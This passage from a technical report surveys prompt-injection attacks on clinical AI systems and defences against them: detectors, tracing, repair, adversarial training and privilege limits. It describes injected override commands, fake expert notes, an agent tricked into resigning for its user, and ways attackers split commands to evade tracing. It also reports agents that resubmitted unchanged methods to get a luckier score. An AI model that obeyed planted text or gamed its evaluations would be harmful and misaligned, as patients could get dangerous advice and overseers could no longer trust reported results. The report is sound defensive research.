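Even if the probe caught every injection, the share of its alarms that were real would still be about 2%. For half of the alarms to be real, the false positive rate would have to fall from 0.5% to about 0.01%. The hospital would have to test the probe on about 30,000 clean documents, with no false alarms, to be 95% confident that the rate was below 0.01%. Hauke and colleagues' study included 50 clean letters, which is far too few to show this.

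False alarms are a bigger problem when a patient's file contains many documents. If each clean document independently has a 0.5% chance of triggering a false alarm, a file of 200 clean documents has a 63% chance of triggering at least one.

In the example, a document that passes the probe has about a one in 700,000 chance of containing an injection. But this figure applies only to the kinds of attack on which the researchers measured the error rates. If the probe can't detect a fake laboratory result, passing the probe is no evidence that the result is genuine.

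A second detector can remove many of the false alarms. Suppose it confirms 90% of the real alarms and only 1% of the false ones. That leaves 89 real alarms and 50 false ones, so about 64% are real. But if both detectors react to ordinary medical instructions, the second might confirm half of the false alarms, and only about 3% of the remaining alarms would be real. The second detector, like a second human reader, should therefore rely on different evidence from the first, such as who wrote the document or whether the laboratory has a matching result.

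### What to do after an alarm

With these numbers, a hospital shouldn't show doctors a red warning for every alarm. About 98% of the warnings would be wrong, and doctors would soon learn to ignore them. Liu and colleagues expect that users will eventually abandon a detector that raises many false alarms.

The system can instead hold back its advice briefly while it runs the second check. At the speeds Zou and colleagues measured, the probe would take about nine hours of computing time to screen a million documents, and PromptArmor would take 12 days. Running PromptArmor on only the 5,100 flagged documents would take about an hour and a half. Staff spending five minutes on each flagged document would need 425 hours.

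If the second check also raises an alarm, a person should review the case before the advice reaches the doctor, as Hauke and colleagues propose. Meanwhile, the doctor should know that the system has withheld its advice and should work from the original record, because a patient who needs urgent treatment can't wait for the review.

Some systems, such as the one Chennabasappa and colleagues designed, respond automatically. The software drops any page that PromptGuard 2 flags, and a second tool, AlignmentCheck, halts an agent if its actions diverge from the user's request. Halting makes sense when an agent is about to send private data to a stranger. AlignmentCheck is less suited to catching bad advice, because a system that recommends nifedipine when a doctor asks for a blood pressure drug has done what the doctor asked.

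Dropping a whole document can itself cause harm. In one set of AgentDojo results from *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), agents under attack completed 32% of their tasks with a detector in place and 70% when the system instead repeated the user's request. A dropped referral letter might contain the only mention of an allergy. An attacker who knew that the system dropped flagged documents could get a genuine letter removed by adding an obvious injection to it.

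Cutting out only the suspicious passage preserves more of the record. With PromptArmor on GPT-4.1, agents under attack completed 72% of their tasks, compared with 64% without a defence. But the program that finds the passage allows any text between the words it searches for, so it could also delete genuine sentences. A hospital should make such cuts only in the copy that the model reads, mark each cut, and keep the original for the doctor and the investigators.

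A confirmed injection should also change how the hospital treats other documents from the same source. If one in ten of them contains an injection, rather than one in 10,000, about 96% of the probe's alarms on that source will be real. The hospital can then reasonably block the source, hold any advice that depends on it, and look for patients whose advice it has already affected.

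## Tracing and correcting a manipulated decision

After an alarm, a hospital still has to find the text that changed the advice and work out what the advice should have been. The most direct method is to remove part of the record, run the system again and see whether the advice changes.

Investigators need a saved copy of exactly what the model received, because the record or the search results may have changed since the decision. To test a passage's effect, they should blank it out in that copy rather than delete it from the document collection, because a deletion can change which other documents the system retrieves. The model's answers can vary from run to run, so investigators should compare several runs with the passage and several without it.

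### Scoring each passage

The simplest procedure, leave-one-out, removes each passage in turn and measures how much less likely the original output becomes:

score = P(output | all passages) − P(output | all passages except this one)

Scoring each passage by removing it fails when an attacker plants the same false guideline twice. Removing either copy changes nothing, because the other still misleads the model, so both score zero. Giving the model one passage at a time finds both copies but misses passages that work only in combination. *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that concludes that Alice is taller than Charlie from two passages, one stating that Alice is taller than Bob and the other that Bob is taller than Charlie. Neither passage supports the conclusion alone.

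Shapley values, which come from game theory, handle both situations. A passage's Shapley value is the average amount by which it raises the probability of the output when the passages are added to an empty prompt one at a time, taken over all possible orders. The table shows the score of each of two planted passages, assuming the output is certain when the condition in the first column holds and impossible otherwise.

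| Condition for the output | Leave-one-out | One passage at a time | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either passage is present | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Both passages are present | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

Fifty passages have about 10¹⁵ possible combinations, too many to test, so investigators can only sample them. TracLLM reduces the computation by scoring groups of passages. To find the five passages among 200 that caused a decision, it can start with ten groups of 20, keep the five highest-scoring groups, split each in half and repeat until every group contains one passage. In one test on a poisoned collection, TracLLM found 89% of the planted texts.

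Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025) avoid most of this work in *AttnTrace* by using the model's attention weights, which show how much the output draws on each token of the input. They found that averaging all the weights in each passage worked less well, because most tokens add noise and several planted passages split the attention between them. AttnTrace therefore averages only the five highest weights in each passage and repeats the calculation on 30 random selections of 40% of the passages.

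### Accuracy and cost

Wang, Geng and colleagues compared these methods on Llama-3.1-8B. In one experiment, they inserted the same command five times into texts averaging about 11,000 words. In another, they added five false passages per question to a large collection of texts and had the system retrieve 50 passages. Each method then flagged five pieces of text as suspect. Precision is the share of those that were malicious.

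| Method | Commands: precision | Commands: seconds per case | False passages: precision | False passages: seconds per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 17% | 192 | 27% | 27 |
| One passage at a time | 94% | 4 | 77% | 2 |
| Sampled Shapley values | 68% | 456 | 75% | 146 |
| TracLLM | 94% | 404 | 80% | 135 |
| Model cites its own sources | 22% | 2 | 68% | 1 |
| AttnTrace | 99% | 22 | 95% | 8 |

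Leave-one-out, which removes one passage at a time, probably did badly because four copies of the command remained after each removal. Testing each passage alone traced commands as well as TracLLM did, because one copy was enough to manipulate the model. It also took a hundredth of the time. Asking the model to cite its sources takes little compute, but an attacker can tell it what to cite.

When two planted passages worked only in combination, TracLLM and AttnTrace each found at least 91% of the planted passages. However, both methods always flagged five passages, so only about 40% of the passages they flagged were malicious. Deleting all five from a patient's record could remove an allergy entry along with the planted text.

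Suppliers of proprietary models don't provide attention weights, so Wang, Geng and colleagues used a much smaller Llama model to trace GPT-5's answers. Removing the suspected text cut the success rate of injected commands from 60% to zero. It cut the success rate of false passages from 42% to 4%, which is how often GPT-5 gave the attacker's answer when there was no attack.

An attacker can try to avoid being traced. When Wang, Geng and colleagues optimised a planted passage to draw less attention, the attack still succeeded in up to 98% of cases, but AttnTrace found the passage every time. Splitting a command into four pieces was better at avoiding detection, and AttnTrace found only 77% to 87% of the pieces. Flagging ten passages instead of five raised this to between 88% and 98%, but more than half of the flagged passages were then not part of the attack.

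Tracing can also help a detector handle long documents. DataSentinel, the secret-string test, raised a false alarm on every clean text in this study. When it checked only the three passages that AttnTrace ranked highest, its false positive rate fell to 6%, but it then missed up to 21% of attacks.

### Searching a poisoned document collection

A hospital that finds one planted guideline has to look for others, including ones the system didn't retrieve this time. *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes RAGForensics, which starts from a wrong answer that a user has reported. It asks a language model whether each retrieved passage is meant to induce that answer, regardless of whether the answer is true. It sets aside the passages the model flags, retrieves replacements and repeats the check until it has a full set with none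 flagged.

RAGForensics classified 97.4% to 99.6% of passages correctly across three attacks and three collections. Zhang, Liu and colleagues also propose asking the original question again after the search. If the same wrong answer recurs, they attribute it to the model rather than to an attack. However, a malicious passage that the search missed could also explain the answer.

*Who Taught the Lie?* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) reports that RAGForensics fails when an attacker disguises the connection between the passage and the answer. The paper's own system, RAGOrigin, scores each passage on its similarity to the question and its influence on the answer, then automatically separates high scores from low ones. But Wang, Geng and colleagues found that both systems did poorly against split commands, because they score each passage separately.

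Once investigators have the right document, they can narrow the search to a few words. Cui and Liu (2026) illustrate this in *Needle-in-RAG* with a system that names Sydney as the capital of Australia, although one of its three retrieved passages correctly names Canberra. Their program blanks out passages and reruns the model to find the one with the most influence. It then does the same with sentences and phrases, and finally shortens the phrase while checking that removing it still stops the wrong answer. Limits at each stage keep the search to a few dozen reruns per round. The rest of the document, which may be accurate, can stay.

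All these methods identify influential text, whether or not it is false or malicious. Google's search summaries once suggested adding glue to pizza sauce, and Wang, Zou and colleagues trace this to a Reddit joke that nobody had planted as an attack. Applied to a correct diagnosis, the same methods would identify the decisive test result. Omissions are harder still to trace, because investigators must first know that the summary should have mentioned, for example, a kidney cancer. They can then look for the passage whose removal makes the summary mention it.

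### Why agents don't correct one another

In principle, a group of AI agents could catch planted text without any of this, because one agent might object when another accepts the text. Sakib and colleagues tested this idea on two systems. MDAgents rates how complex each case is and, based on that rating, assigns the case to a single agent, a team or several teams. In MedAgents, specialist agents analyse the case separately, then vote on a joint report and revise it until they agree.

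On Qwen3.8-27B, attacks succeeded less often against the multi-agent systems MDAgents (26.8%) and MedAgents (21.7%) than against a single model (28.7%). On Llama-3.3-70B, they succeeded more often against MDAgents (60.9%) than against a single model (52.2%).

Voting, like a second human reader, helps most when mistakes are independent. If each of five agents is independently wrong 30% of the time, the majority is wrong only 16% of the time. But if the same passage misleads all five at once, the majority is also wrong 30% of the time. In these systems, every agent reads the same record, so none has a clean version to argue from. Discussion can make matters worse, because an agent that was uncertain about the planted claim then receives several messages repeating it.

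Sakib and colleagues' main experiment used 591 US medical licensing questions from the MedQA collection. Each of eight attacks added one passage to the end of the record that favoured a randomly chosen wrong option. The table gives the attacks' success rates, as defined in the first section, against MDAgents with and without the repair described below.

| Attack | Qwen: before | Qwen: after | Llama: before | Llama: after |
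|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command to ignore earlier instructions | 57.6% | 9.1% | 99.8% | 14.3% |
| Command to play a character freed from medical evidence | 6.6% | 0.9% | 97.1% | 15.2% |
| Smooth transition from the case to the wrong answer | 19.7% | 1.9% | 49.9% | 3.1% |
| Invented publication | 23.7% | 2.3% | 74.6% | 4.0% |
| Claimed expert consensus | 38.3% | 5.3% | 53.4% | 5.6% |
| Fake decision-support alert | 23.9% | 4.4% | 34.7% | 6.2% |
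| Claimed specialist opinion | 6.2% | 1.3% | 35.8% | 5.4% |
| Appeal to logic | 38.1% | 4.4% | 41.8% | 5.4% |

### Checking judgments against findings

The repair relies on the finding that models often have the knowledge to recognise bad advice but don't apply it while making a decision. When a model had followed a planted passage, Sakib and colleagues asked the same model to judge that passage separately against the patient's findings. It rejected the passage in 84% to 89% of cases.

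The repair runs after the system has answered and doesn't require access to its internals. In the newborn's case, MDAgents had recommended reassurance, and the repair went as follows:

1. **Separate findings from judgments.** A small language model labels each sentence. Symptoms, history and test results are findings, while diagnoses, recommendations and general medical claims are judgments. The planted expert-consensus note is a judgment, and so is a genuine statement that a detectable viral load puts the newborn at high risk.
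2. **Screen for influence.** A larger model looks for any judgment that supports the system's answer or rules out an alternative. If it finds none, the answer stands. Here, the planted note supports reassurance, so the repair continues.
3. **Check the judgments.** The larger model compares each judgment with the findings and its own medical knowledge. It doesn't receive the system's answer, and its instructions are to ignore who supposedly made each claim, so the words "expert consensus" should carry no weight. The statement about high risk passes and the planted note fails.
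4. **Remove and decide again.** The program deletes the failed note, leaves everything else unchanged and runs MDAgents once more. It recommends zidovudine.

Separating the sentences prevents the planted note from being used as evidence for itself. When Sakib and colleagues skipped that step in a test of 100 cases, the expert-consensus attack succeeded in 33% to 40% of them, compared with 10% under the full repair. Skipping the screening step didn't lower attack success below the full repair's rate, but the system had to answer again 70% to 93% more often.

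### Comparison with existing defences

The next table compares the repair with seven existing defences, again for MDAgents on MedQA. The first three change only the prompt. One warns the model about manipulation, one repeats the task after the record, and one puts markers around the record.

| Defence | Qwen: attack success | Qwen: clean accuracy | Llama: attack success | Llama: clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
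| None | 26.8% | 89.3% | 60.9% | 81.4% |
| Warning | 18.7% | 90.5% | 61.1% | 78.8% |
| Repeated task | 25.7% | 90.5% | 55.5% | 78.2% |
| Markers | 27.8% | 90.5% | 62.0% | 80.2% |
| PromptGuard 2 | 18.7% | 89.3% | 36.3% | 81.4% |
| DataSentinel | 18.3% | 89.3% | 37.0% | 81.4% |
| PromptArmor | 15.0% | 90.7% | 23.9% | 80.4% |
| Meta-SecAlign | not applicable | not applicable | 54.7% | 61.9% |
| Repair | 3.7% | 89.0% | 7.4% | 81.2% |

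Across all five combinations of system and model, the repair reduced attack success to between 3.7% and 7.4% and lowered clean accuracy by at most 0.4 percentage points. PromptArmor, the strongest alternative on average, mainly stopped commands. The expert-consensus note still succeeded against it in 32.4% of cases on Qwen and 43.5% on Llama.

The repair also worked on MedMisBench, which adds misleading context, such as fabricated rules, to questions from three medical collections. For MDAgents on Qwen, attack success fell from 25.5–36.1% across the collections to 3.8–5.4%.

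The results on MPIB, the benchmark with unsafe advice in retrieved documents, were weaker. The share of harmful free-text answers fell from 26.5% to 14.1% for MDAgents on Qwen, and from 33.3% to 19.9% on Llama. One possible reason is that a question with a few retrieved documents contains fewer patient findings to check against. MPIB also counts any harmful answers the model would have given without an attack. Severe harm on Llama fell more sharply, from 10.0% to 2.1%.

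Qwen3.8-27B was the main judge of harm on MPIB and also checked the judgments, so it could make the same mistakes in both roles. But when a different model regraded MDAgents' answers on Qwen, it found a similar fall in harmful answers, from 145 out of 582 to 76.

### Attackers who adapt

Sakib and colleagues also wrote attacks aimed at each step of the repair. In one, they presented a recommendation as a finding. In another, they argued against the other options without naming the attacker's choice, and in another they claimed that someone had already verified that choice against the findings. On 100 MedQA cases with Qwen, these attacks succeeded 19% to 52% of the time without the repair and 3% to 14% with it.

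Attacks succeeded more often when the attacker was a language model that could read the system's answer and rewrite the planted text up to five times. It succeeded in 27% to 35% of cases with the repair, compared with 54% to 84% without it. This attacker had no information about the repair, so one that knew about it and could practise on a copy of the system might succeed more often.

### Genuine advice that the repair deletes

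When the repair missed a planted passage, the error usually occurred at the checking step. In cases where the system had followed the attack, the first step labelled 97% of planted passages as judgments, the screening step passed on 96% of those, and the checking step rejected 87% of what remained. Multiplied together, these rates mean that the repair removed about 81% of the planted passages and left roughly one in five in the record.

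A repair can also make the opposite mistake and remove good advice. Sakib and colleagues tested for this by adding true notes that supported the correct answer. On MedQA, such a note raised the accuracy of MDAgents on Qwen from 89% to 98%, but only to 93% with the repair. On the hardest questions in MedMisBench, a true note raised accuracy from 37% to 83%, and the repair lowered that to 52%.

The losses are largest where the model lacks the knowledge to confirm the note. This is a serious problem for hospitals, because doctors ask for specialist opinions on the cases they find hardest. The main experiment showed only a tiny loss in clean accuracy, probably because exam questions contain few opinions from other doctors. A hospital should therefore show the doctor every sentence that the repair removes.

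The extra checks cost about $2 per 1,000 exam-length records at October 2026 prices, not counting the system's second answer. The first step makes a separate model call for every sentence, so checking a real record of several hundred pages would cost much more.

### When the findings are false

The repair assumes that the patient's findings are true. If an attacker changed the viral load in the newborn's case from detectable to undetectable, the first step would label the false result as a finding, and the checking step would use it as evidence. The genuine warning of high risk would then contradict the findings, so the repair might delete the warning and keep the false result.

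Sakib and colleagues place altered findings outside the scope of their method and say that such findings have to be checked at the source. A hospital could compare the record with the laboratory's own system, or repeat the test if the attacker might have reached that system too. Tracing could show that the decision depended on the viral load, so staff would know to verify that result first.

Deleted information is a related problem. If an attacker erases an allergy from a patient's record, rerunning the system on the remaining text gives the same dangerous advice.

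### Withholding, restoring or referring

The simplest alternative to repair is to withhold the answer, as PromptGuard 2 and DataSentinel did in the comparison. The system gave no answer for any record they flagged, and this counted as a failed attack even though the patient got no advice. Unlike the repair, PromptGuard 2 stopped every attack that used a command, but it had no effect on the six persuasive attacks. A hospital could withhold answers when it finds an obvious command and use the repair for everything else, though Sakib and colleagues tested the two only separately.

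Restoring an earlier version of the record can recover an erased allergy or the original value of an altered test result, which removing text cannot do. The hospital needs a complete history of changes and a good idea of when the tampering began. Restoring a version that is too old would lose genuine results, and a newborn's record may have no useful earlier version. Staff would have to verify each later finding before adding it back, then run the system on the restored record.

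A person can make checks that none of these programs can, such as phoning the laboratory, asking the supposed specialist or examining the patient. These checks are the best option when a finding is in doubt or the repair has removed a specialist's opinion, but they take staff time. The repair intervened in about 1% of exam records without planted text, so referring every intervention would send about 100 of every 10,000 clean records to a reviewer.

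The reviewer should receive the original record, the removed text and its source, and the system's answers before and after the repair. In the newborn's case, a reviewer who saw the answer change from reassurance to zidovudine would know to check the disputed note and the viral load. If there isn't time for these checks, the doctor has to decide from the findings staff can confirm immediately.

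## Repairing the model and the software around it

Removing the planted note corrected the newborn's treatment, but the same note could mislead the system about the next patient. A lasting repair changes either the model, so that it resists such text, or the surrounding software, so that the text can't reach the model or can do little harm if it does. A hospital that rents a model over the internet can usually change its own software, but it depends on the supplier to change the model's weights.

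### Training against the worst case

In adversarial training, a developer replaces the ordinary loss with the worst loss that an attacker could cause. In the notation used earlier for evasion, the developer looks for weights that:

minimise the average over training cases of [the largest *L*(*f*(*x* + δ), *y*) with no value in δ larger than ε]

The part in brackets is the attacker's problem. The developer has to solve it again whenever the weights change, because an attack on an earlier version of the model may not work on the current one. Solving it exactly is infeasible for a large network, so the developer approximates the solution by running a few steps of projected gradient descent on each training case, then trains the model on the altered case.

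Each attack step takes about as much computing as an ordinary training step. With seven attack steps, every update needs eight gradient calculations instead of one, so a model that would have taken a day to train takes about eight days. Using fewer steps takes less computing, but a model trained on weak attacks may learn to resist only weak attacks. The protection also depends on the kind of change used in training, so a classifier trained against tiny changes to every pixel may still fail on a printed patch.

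Adversarial training can also lower clean accuracy, because a feature that is useful on honest cases may be easy to manipulate. Suppose a lender has 100 weak features. On honest applications, each one leans towards the right answer by 0.05 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.25. If the features are independent, their total averages 5 in that direction, with a standard deviation of 2.5, and a model that adds them up is right about 97.7% of the time. An attacker who can shift every feature by 0.1 towards the wrong answer moves the total by 10, so the average becomes −5 and accuracy falls to 2.3%.

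Suppose the lender has also verified one fact itself, such as whether the applicant repaid an earlier loan, and this fact alone gives the right answer 80% of the time. Adversarial training would push the model to ignore the 100 weak features and use the verified fact. Accuracy under attack would rise from 2.3% to 80%, but accuracy on honest applications would fall from 97.7% to 80%. If all mistakes were equally harmful, adversarial training would help the lender only if more than about 19% of applications were attacks.

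### The smallest change that meets stated requirements

Adversarial training changes the whole model and guarantees nothing about any particular case. Provable repair starts from a list of cases that the model must get right and looks for the smallest change to the weights, Δ, that achieves this:

minimise the size of Δ, so that the model with weights θ + Δ gives the required output on every listed case

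For example, a model might multiply two readings by the weights 1 and −1, add the results, and recommend treatment if the total is above 0. Patient A has readings of 1 and 2 and needs treatment, but scores −1. The developer requires a score of at least 1 for A. The smallest change to the weights that achieves this adds 0.4 to the first and 0.8 to the second, but it also makes the model recommend treatment for patient B, who doesn't need it. The developer therefore also requires a score of 0 or less for B.

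| Patient | Readings | Correct advice | Original score | Repaired for A | Repaired for A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2 | Treat | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1, 1 | Don't treat | 0 | 1.2 | 0 |
| C | 2, 1 | Treat | 1 | 2.6 | −1 |

The smallest repair that satisfies both constraints changes the weights to −1 and 1 and is about three times as large as the repair for A alone. The repaired model is correct for A and B, but patient C, whom the original model would have treated, now goes untreated. Adding a third constraint to protect C doesn't help, because no pair of weights satisfies all three.

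A real network has far more weights, so a few constraints seldom conflict this badly. Repair methods usually change one layer and hold the others fixed. If they change the last layer, the scores change in proportion to the weights, and a standard solver can find the smallest repair or prove that none exists. A change to an earlier layer passes through all the later ones, which makes the problem much harder.

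The guarantee covers only the cases on the list, and extending it to ranges of cases quickly becomes impractical. Suppose the developer wants the right answer for every patient whose readings are within 0.1 of A's. With two readings, that range is a square, and for a linear model, checking its four corners is enough. With 20 readings there are about a million corners, and with 100 there are more than 10³⁰. There are ways to check a linear model without testing every corner, but a deep network isn't linear across the whole range, so each linear piece needs its own check.

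Provable repair is harder still for language models. A last layer that connects 5,376 activations to a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens has about 172 million weights. To make the model rank one drug's name first at one point in one answer, the developer must satisfy 31,999 inequalities, one for each other token. The proof would then apply only to the exact text of one letter, and would not cover the same letter with a comma added. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, write that worst-case guarantees for machine learning currently exist only for small models in toy settings. Provable repair is therefore more plausible for a small risk score than for the model that advised on the newborn.

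### Turning attacks into training data

Text has no equivalent of ε, since an attacker can rewrite a whole paragraph. Developers of language models instead use automated red-teaming to find texts that successfully attack the current model, train the model to resist them, and search again.

Google DeepMind does this for its Gemini models. In its main test, the attacker plants text in an email or document and wants Gemini to call a function that sends the user's private data elsewhere. The attacker doesn't know the data or the user's exact request, so the search program looks for one text that works across many invented conversations. In the black-box version, it tries to minimise:

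loss = conversations in which the text fails / conversations tried

A text that works in 30 of 100 conversations has a loss of 0.70, and the program keeps changes that lower the loss. In the grey-box version, the attacker can also see or estimate the model's output probabilities, and so can tell when a failed attempt came close to working.

Shi, Lin and colleagues continuously run several such searches against past, current and future versions of Gemini, and they used the results in training Gemini 2.5. They acknowledge academic evidence that adversarial training can harm ordinary performance, but report that a concerted effort made models harder to attack without a noticeable loss on other tasks. Meta-SecAlign's much lower clean accuracy on medical questions suggests that this result doesn't hold for every model and task.

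Shi, Lin and colleagues also found that more capable models weren't always safer, because a model that follows instructions well may also follow an attacker's. Many defences that did well on a fixed set of attacks failed when the attacker adapted slightly. They conclude that training can't cover every possible attack and that the surrounding software must also protect the system.

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a similar loop for Atlas, a browser with an agent that can click and type for the user. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train a language model to attack the agent. This attacker writes an injection and sends it to a simulator, which runs the agent and returns a full record of its reasoning and actions. The attacker can revise and retest the injection several times before committing to a final version. It gets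 better feedback than an outside attacker would, because outsiders can't see the agent's reasoning.

In one attack OpenAI found, a malicious email told the Atlas agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and resigned on the user's behalf. OpenAI trains new versions of the agent on the attacks that currently succeed, and has already released one such version to all Atlas users. It also uses records of the attacks to improve monitoring and other safeguards outside the model. OpenAI published no success rates from before or after the retraining, so its account doesn't show how well the method works.

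OpenAI trained a later system, GPT-Red, at the same time as a varied group of defending models, rewarding GPT-Red for causing failures and the defenders for resisting. The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI* reports that GPT-Red found successful attacks in 84% of test scenarios, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. According to The Hacker News (2026), OpenAI used GPT-Red in training GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed one-sixth as often as GPT-5.5 on a benchmark of direct prompt injections.

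A sixfold improvement could mean a fall from 60% to 10% or from 0.6% to 0.1%, and a hospital would need to know which. The two models came out four months apart and probably differ in other ways, so GPT-Red may not account for all of the improvement. Shi, Lin and colleagues use "direct" for hostile text that the user submits, as opposed to text in a retrieved document. If OpenAI uses the word in the same sense, the sixfold figure doesn't cover a planted referral letter.

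These loops mainly train models to ignore commands that divert them from the user's task, and planted evidence doesn't divert them from it. To train a clinical model against planted evidence, a developer would need records with and without a false note, and the right answer for each patient. The training data would also need genuine specialist notes that ought to change the answer. Without them, the model could learn to discount every outside opinion. Sakib and colleagues' repair made this mistake when it deleted true notes.

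### Training the attacker, defender and judge together

A fixed judge can limit this kind of training loop, because the attacker may learn to exploit the judge's mistakes and the defender may learn to give whatever answers the judge rates highly. *TriPlay-RL* (Tan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trains the judge as well, updating the attacker, defender and judge in turn. Training starts from 1,800 prompts, made by disguising each of 200 harmful requests in nine ways.

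The attacker earns points for prompts that work on several different models and keep the original harmful aim, and loses points for repeating earlier successes. The judge learns from labels on which several other models have voted. The defender's reward has three levels:

| Defender's answer | Reward |
|---|---|
| Unsafe | −1 |
| Safe, but only a refusal | 0 |
| Safe and helpful | 1 |

The middle reward level discourages the defender from refusing everything. If its helpful answers are safe 90% of the time, its average reward is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, compared with 0 for refusing every request, so training favours trying to help. Refusing would earn more on average only if the chance of a safe and helpful answer fell below half.

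After ten rounds, attacks on the 14-billion-parameter defender succeeded 4.6% of the time on JailBreakBench, down from 31.5%, and 4.4% on AIR-Bench, down from 13.9%. The defender's scores on four tests of reasoning, coding and instruction-following changed by less than one percentage point. The attacker's success rate against an ordinary Qwen3-8B model rose from 22% to 68% over 16 rounds.

The two benchmarks contain fixed attacks, so the defender's low rates don't show how it would do against an attacker that adapts. Tan and colleagues studied requests for harmful content, which a model can recognise without knowing anything about a patient, whereas in a hospital the judge would have to tell a good prescription from a bad one.

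Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) point out in *ACEA* that training both sides is impossible without access to their weights. They built a test arena that doesn't need this access. One result shows how easily a defence can get undeserved credit. In a run of 30 attacks, a minimal defence had a perfect record although it blocked nothing, because the model behind it refused every time.

### Automated researchers

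In these loops, software supplies the attacks and people choose the training method. Researchers have begun to automate that choice too. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an agent that fine-tunes language models to reduce failures such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), political bias and some jailbreaks.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested a larger system on ten kinds of failure, one at a time. Four agents first surveyed the literature. Five others, running on Claude Opus 4.8, then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposed a training method, wrote a short paper describing it before seeing any results, and submitted the code to a monitor for approval. The agent then trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one GPU. The agents shared their results and built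 on one another's code.

Three to five benchmarks measured each failure. For each benchmark, the score was the share of the gap to a perfect result that the training had closed:

share closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

A model that improved from 0.6 to 0.9 had closed 75% of the gap to 1.0. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which penalises uneven results. Shares of 80%, 80% and 10% have an ordinary average of 57% but a geometric mean of 40%. If any benchmark shows no improvement, the geometric mean is zero. The system also rejected methods that clearly lowered the model's scores in general knowledge, mathematics or instruction-following.

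The agents found an improvement for all ten failures. Anthropic, where two of the researchers worked, reports that these improvements closed between 26% and 96% of the gap. For every failure, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, though the original models had only about 2 to 7 billion parameters.

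Chen and colleagues also asked 28 safety researchers for ideas, giving each up to eight hours. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven failures that the humans addressed. But the humans could not test and revise their ideas before submitting them, while the agents' best method was chosen from about 150 scored attempts, some of which will have scored well by luck. Chen and colleagues classed 39 of the 1,601 methods as cheating, and in 26 of those cases the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score.

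In a trial on a larger model, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours designing training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. Training on the best dataset, which contained only about 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the gap on an automated behavioural audit. The version that Anthropic released after its full alignment training closed 72%. The same kind of audit had guided the search for the data, so the comparison may overstate how well the automated method works.

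Most of the ten failures aren't attacks. Sycophancy, hallucination, social bias and concealed uncertainty can occur when every record is genuine, and under the definition used here they are ordinary errors. An attacker may exploit them, for instance by suggesting a diagnosis to a sycophantic model, but the fault is in the model's usual behaviour, and a benchmark can measure it in advance.

The exceptions are jailbreaks and prompt injection, in which someone supplies hostile text. Even there, the agents trained the models against known families of attack. The researchers also tested the best method for each failure with an automated audit that simulates adversarial conversations of up to five turns, and the trained models did better than the originals in almost every comparison. But the work on injection covered instructions hidden in data, not false evidence. Retraining also can't secure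 the stolen account or unguarded text field that let an attacker in, and there is no benchmark for measuring progress against a secret backdoor.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes a further danger, that automated research could produce convincing results with errors that neither people nor agents notice. Chen and colleagues reduced this danger by choosing failures with established benchmarks. A hospital could do something similar for a known attack with a definite right answer, such as the nifedipine note. This would be much harder for summaries that leave out something important, unless clinicians first listed what each summary should contain. The hospital would also need its own check for lost abilities, because a model could keep its scores in mathematics and general knowledge but get worse at dosing.

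### Limiting what hostile text can do

A developer who can't make a model resist every attack can still limit the damage. It is safest to assume that an attacker may have written any of the model's output, so the software should give that output no more power than it would give input from a stranger.

Suppose a hospital lets doctors ask questions about its records in ordinary language, and a model turns each question into a database query. Text planted in one patient's record could make the model write a query that deletes results or fetches other patients' files. Telling the model not to write such queries still leaves the decision to the model, which the attacker has manipulated. If the hospital instead gives the program a read-only account that can open only the current patient's record, the database will reject any such query.

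OpenAI similarly advises Atlas users to keep the agent logged out of websites it doesn't need, check important actions before confirming them, and give it narrow instructions. A hospital could apply the same rules by letting a model draft a prescription but not send one.

Software can also restrict what reaches the model. For example, one program could read a referral letter and extract only the patient's diagnoses, drugs, doses, allergies and test results, each into its own field. A separate model would base its advice on those fields and on guidelines from a collection that only the hospital's pharmacists can edit. A false prescribing note in the letter would have no field to go into. The program would still have to check each field, for example by accepting only drug names from a fixed list, because an attacker could otherwise put a command in the allergy field.

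With this design, a specialist's opinion wouldn't fit into the fields either, so the doctor would have to read it separately. A false test result would still get through, because it belongs in a field that the system needs. The redesigned report-writing program described earlier had a similar limit, since most of the attacks that still worked against it changed the diagnosis.

### Flaws that need a language model

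Ma, Rong and colleagues (2026) studied how often published security flaws involve this boundary between model and software in *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities*. They collected 2,888 flaws in open-source AI components, and five researchers examined how an attacker would exploit each one. The team kept 116 flaws in software that uses language models. In 41 of these, the attack works only if a model takes part, for example by writing a harmful query. In the other 75, the attacker can bypass the model, for example by uploading a malicious file.

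The team turned all 116 flaws into a benchmark called LiLCVE, where software can attempt a repair and test the result. They tested five repair programs on it, each paired with four language models. A patch counted as correct only if the software built, every version of the attack failed, and the normal functions still worked. The average success rate was 25.8% on flaws that involve a model and 36.6% on the others.

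The type of flaw made a large difference. The table adds up the results from all 20 combinations of program and model for the 41 flaws that involve a model. Two of the programs could repair only software written in Python, so they didn't attempt every flaw.

| What the software does with the model's output | Flaws | Correct patches |
|---|---|---|
| Runs it as code or a formula | 20 | 135 of 400 (34%) |
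| Sends it to a database as a query | 7 | 16 of 132 (12%) |
| Lets it choose a tool or the tool's inputs | 7 | 12 of 116 (10%) |
| Displays it as a web page or formatted text | 4 | 5 of 64 (8%) |
| Parses it and passes it to other code | 3 | 33 of 60 (55%) |

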